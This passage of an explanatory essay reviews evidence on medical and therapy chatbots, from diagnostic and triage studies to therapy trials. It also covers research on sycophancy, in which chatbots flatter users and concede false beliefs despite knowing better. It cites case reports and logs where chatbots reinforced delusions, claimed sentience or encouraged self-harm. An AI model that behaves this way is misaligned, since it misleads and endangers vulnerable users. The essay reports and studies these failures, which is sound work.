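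Three Google studies partly answer the objection. In the largest, *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots. One left the user to lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. This suggests that better design can reduce the first of the Oxford losses, since a chatbot that asks the right questions does not depend on the patient knowing what to mention.

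SymptomAI also did well against doctors. For 517 users who had received a diagnosis from a clinician, Google asked other clinicians to read the conversations and write their own lists of possible diagnoses. The AI's lists were significantly more likely to include the right one, and blinded reviewers ranked them best of three in over half of the cases. However, the clinicians could not question or examine the patients, and the "right" diagnosis was the one the patient reported receiving. The researchers did not test whether patients made better decisions after seeing the list.

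*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, in conditions closer to ordinary medicine. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients with urgent but not emergency complaints talked to AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. Of the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, 88 had a final diagnosis that appeared on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, and for 55 it was at the top. Blinded physicians judged AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans to be about as good as those of the clinic's doctors, but found the doctors' plans more practical and better value.

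This is a strong result for a chatbot working from text alone, but weak evidence about what AMIE would do unsupervised. The supervising physicians corrected errors after the chats, staff had already screened out emergencies, and patients had to use a computer and have English as their main language. The clinic's doctors also received AMIE's list before their appointments, so their diagnoses were not fully independent of it. And because every patient used AMIE, we can't tell from the study whether any of them were better off for it.

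The third study did compare randomised groups, but both used AI. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, gave people with an upcoming appointment either a plain chatbot or one that took them through a set of steps, such as listing questions for the doctor. Among those who answered the survey, 74% felt prepared after using the structured version, compared with 57% after using the plain one. Clinicians also rated the structured conversations as more thorough. But their ratings did not significantly correlate with the patients' own, which is a reason not to rely on either alone to judge whether the advice was good and met the patient's needs. Only 1,656 of the 5,960 people randomised started a conversation.

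Choosing the right level of care may be harder than diagnosis, and newer products have not clearly solved it. The Next Web describes a February 2026 study in which Ashwin Ramaswamy of Mount Sinai and colleagues gave 60 scenarios to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical service. The service failed to send 51.6% of the true emergencies to an emergency room, including a patient going into respiratory failure. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the way the researchers posed the questions contributed to the failures. That may well be right, and the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower. But Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who helped lead the AMIE study, still advises people never to use a chatbot to decide whether something is an emergency.

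### When the AI advises the doctor

Giving the AI's advice to a clinician should help with the second loss in the Oxford study, because clinicians are better placed than patients to recognise a bad suggestion. The results so far are mixed. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with a chatbot were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one. Both groups did worse than the chatbot alone, so doctors can also fail to use a good answer.

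Clinicians can also accept bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a study of AI advice in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet harmful recommendations, most often about medication, appeared in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, or roughly one encounter in 22. They did not reliably catch harmful advice, though follow-up found no patient who had been hurt as a result.

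Some doctors expect AI to overcome these problems and still see a role for themselves. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees with advocates of autonomous AI that it will eventually be able to interpret messy, real-world cases. He disagrees with them about how much physicians offer beyond diagnosing patients and choosing treatments, and about how long patients will continue to value it.

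### Starting with acne

Utah is testing an AI that does much less than the AI doctor Andreessen promised. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which its AI can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample.

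This design avoids several difficulties of the Oxford trial. The patient already knows roughly what the problem is, does not have to choose among several suggested diagnoses, and is unlikely to come to serious harm from the wrong cream. The stages should also reveal common mistakes while a physician can still correct them, but they can't rule out rare ones. If the first 100 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 it could still be about 0.6%. Those limits may be tolerable for acne cream but are far too loose for drugs that can kill, so Utah would need many more patients, and preferably a comparison group, before giving an AI authority over such drugs.

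## The AI therapist: trial results, flattery and harm to vulnerable users

Therapy is largely conversation, so a chatbot might seem better suited to it than to prescribing drugs. When Andreessen promised everyone an AI therapist in 2023, he could cite little more than a news story. Randomised trials have since given his promise some support, but people have also reportedly become deluded or suicidal during long conversations with chatbots.

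### Therabot and the waiting list

The best-known favourable result comes from Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on material based on established psychotherapy methods. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half, chosen at random, used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among Therabot's users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

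The 51% figure compares users with their own earlier scores. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would improve without treatment, so the gap between Therabot and the waiting list is more meaningful. That gap was smaller, though still significant. But a waiting list is easy to beat. People on it know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help, while Therabot's users got regular prompts, attention and a reason to expect improvement. The trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from these other effects.

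Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations with users and could step in. The researchers warn that without clinicians' oversight, such systems can become dangerous to someone in a crisis. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues as saying that companies neither train nor test existing companion chatbots to treat clinical symptoms. The success of a supervised, purpose-built system is therefore little evidence of what happens when someone confides in an ordinary chatbot without supervision.

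A smaller trial by Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app called ChatMind, to the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT or to no treatment for three weeks. On a standard depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the untreated group, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) with ChatMind and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot produced a significant benefit on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

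This slightly supports Andreessen's promise, since it suggests that people with milder problems may not need a specialist app. But the trial was too small to show that the two chatbots work equally well, and it excluded anyone already in psychiatric treatment. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so their hope of getting better could explain part of the gain. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

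*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, pools more studies and finds similar results. It covers chatbots that teach people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 SD, enough to move the median person to about the 66th percentile of improvement. Across eight studies, they had almost no effect on anxiety.

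Most of the wider research is weaker than this. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found 36 studies in which people seeking support used generative AI. Half had 42 participants or fewer, 26 had no control group, and 35 recruited people without a diagnosed disorder. Neither Heinz's trial nor Kuta's compared a chatbot with a human therapist, so neither can show that AI is a good replacement for one.

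### How approval becomes agreement

The main worry about ordinary chatbots is sycophancy, which comes partly from how companies train them. People rate a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Since people tend to like answers that take their side, the model learns to take their side, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it within days of its release. OpenAI later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests with users, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

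The problem extended beyond one bad update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

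Cheng's team then ran an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and half got a less agreeable one. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

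These effects come from a single conversation about a fairly minor quarrel, and the researchers measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised. But people preferred the chatbot that gave them worse advice, so users' satisfaction is poor evidence that the AI therapist Andreessen promises would help them, and a company that relies on it may make its product worse.

A chatbot's agreement can build on itself over many turns. A user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot agrees. The user takes this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot is mostly repeating his own idea, and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, which now includes the suspicion and its own agreement, so it is more likely to agree again.

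Newer models still give in under pressure. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with each model for up to 25 turns. The user defended a factual error, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, in half the conversations and a stereotype in the other half. The table shows how often each model came to assert the false belief as its own view.

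| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The models got between 2% and 8% of the factual questions wrong at the start, so ignorance explains only a few of their failures on facts. In the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct answer often still appeared there when the model gave in. Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions more than other tactics did, which is a bad sign for conversations with distressed people. The simulated user never backed down and brought a new argument every time, so most real users would get better results. Someone with a delusion might not, because delusions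 are by definition held firmly against contrary evidence.

Making chatbots kinder may worsen the problem. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, cites a study published in Nature in April 2026 that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Andreessen wanted AI to be infinitely compassionate and infinitely knowledgeable, but current training methods may require a trade-off between the two.

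### Evidence of harm, from weakest to strongest

Lawsuits describe some of the worst outcomes but are weak evidence of what caused them. In November 2025 two American legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The press has also reported the suicides of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. A legal complaint gives one side's account, and a single case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

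A psychiatrist's case report is somewhat better evidence, because a doctor has examined the patient and can look for other explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

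Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The absence of drugs, physical illness and family history makes the case more persuasive. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, and talking to a chatbot for hours could have been an early symptom as well as a cause.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express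 it in its next few messages.

The researchers manually checked the messages in which users mentioned suicide or violence. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. They responded worse to thoughts of violence, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often they encouraged it, with 17% in one passage and a third in others.

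These logs suggest that the chatbots played some part in people's illness. We can't tell from them how common such conversations are, because the users or their families came forward after something had gone wrong. There is also no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so we don't know how unusual this much flattery was. An AI labelled most of the messages, and its agreement with human readers was only moderate.

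Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee made an early estimate of how common AI psychosis is by searching the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 cases, or about one patient in 7,700 (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). Of these patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, a finding that *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) also emphasises. The share was 29% among another 28 patients, who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

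The records also suggest that chatbots more often worsen psychosis than start it. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases, was the object of the delusion in another 21%, and rarely set off new symptoms. This fits with the high share of first episodes, because psychosis usually develops gradually. People who have begun to have strange experiences are "hungry for answers", says Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, and they may turn to a chatbot to make sense of what is happening.

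The figure of one in 7,700 is probably too low, since the researchers could count only patients who sought care and whose records mentioned a chatbot. The breakdown by role uses a rating system that nobody has clinically validated, and 28 cases at one hospital is a small sample. Twenty-four of the cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and the researchers connect this timing with that model's sycophancy. But more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had more reason to ask about them, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

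Moore and colleagues report that a search of Danish psychiatric notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the harms in these notes included reinforced false beliefs, encouragement of self-harm and worse eating disorders.

The broadest overview is *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* by Diel, Torous and colleagues, published in npj Digital Medicine in August 2026. Of the 119 relevant papers they found, only seven were about AI psychosis. Six of those were theoretical, and one tested chatbots on simulated users. They concluded that nobody yet knows how often most of the suspected harms occur. Researchers have mostly studied what chatbots write and have seldom followed the people who read it, so the lack of data does not mean that the harms are rare.

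### What a count of 120,000 would mean

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them became deluded, that would be 120,000 people, enough to produce a steady supply of terrible stories even if chatbots had caused none of the delusions. To find out how many they caused, one would need to know how many of the same people would have become deluded anyway:

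cases caused = number of users × (rate with chatbots − rate the same people would have had without them)

One in 10,000 is 10 in 100,000. If nine in 100,000 would have become deluded without a chatbot, chatbots caused 12,000 of the 120,000 cases. If 10 would have, chatbots caused none, and if 11 would have, they prevented 12,000. The count is 120,000 in all three situations, so we can't use it to determine which is true.

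OpenAI's own figures also don't show that ChatGPT made its users vulnerable. According to Diel and colleagues, the company estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress, such as suicidal thoughts. But many people are suicidal in any given week, and some of them will write to a chatbot about it. The estimate is still a good reason to make ChatGPT safe for vulnerable people, because it shows how many of them use it.

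The count is also uncertain, because OpenAI used software to identify these users and no outsider has checked the results. When Moore's team reviewed the messages their own AI had flagged, they confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. Software can also miss people who describe their distress indirectly, so the true number could be higher or lower.

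### Are patience and sympathy part of the problem?

Skeptics object that chatbots sometimes fail as therapists, but their deeper worry is that the infinite patience and compassion Andreessen promised may themselves be harmful. Therapists have to challenge their patients, and Moore and colleagues warn that a chatbot can't do this if it dismisses evidence against a user's beliefs. When a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for the twentieth time whether he has locked the door, patient reassurance brings relief, but the relief strengthens his urge to ask again.

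Sessions with a human therapist end, which limits how long a patient can talk, but a chatbot is available at any hour. Diel and colleagues describe a theory that this constant availability could contribute to psychosis by depriving vulnerable people of sleep and drawing them away from others. The theory is plausible but largely untested.

I think the objection is right about unlimited agreement but less convincing about sympathy. Acknowledging that someone is frightened is different from agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. Sheffield recommends validating the patient's experience to win his trust, so that he can begin to rely on clinicians and family to make sense of it. A good AI therapist could be endlessly kind about the fear while still doubting that the neighbours are spying.

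There is some evidence that companies can train chatbots to be less sycophantic. In Tang's test, GPT-5.6 Terra never gave in to a stereotype within five turns, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 41% of the time, so the failure is avoidable. Cheng's participants rated the less agreeable chatbot only slightly lower, which suggests that honesty need not drive many customers away. But even Terra accepted 65% of the false facts within 25 turns. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT and found that GPT-5 did better than the free product, but all three often responded inappropriately. Setting limits may be harder than reducing flattery, because a user whose chatbot ends the conversation can open another one.

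Another reply is that chatbots may look more harmful than they are because distressed people seek them out. Diel and colleagues cite a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that only find more unhappiness among heavy users. Chatbots could still make some people worse, and if the most vulnerable people are especially likely to use them, safety in long conversations matters more.

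The argument that a chatbot is better than nothing is hard to dismiss. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in rich countries, and 8% in poorer ones, get minimally adequate treatment, and that waits for mental health services average more than three months. A few weeks with a chatbot seem worth trying for someone with mild depression and nobody to talk to, but a chatbot could easily be worse than nothing if it confirms the fears of someone in the first weeks of psychosis. People in both situations will use a chatbot that is open to everyone, and the trials that found benefits provide little evidence about its effects on people in early psychosis.
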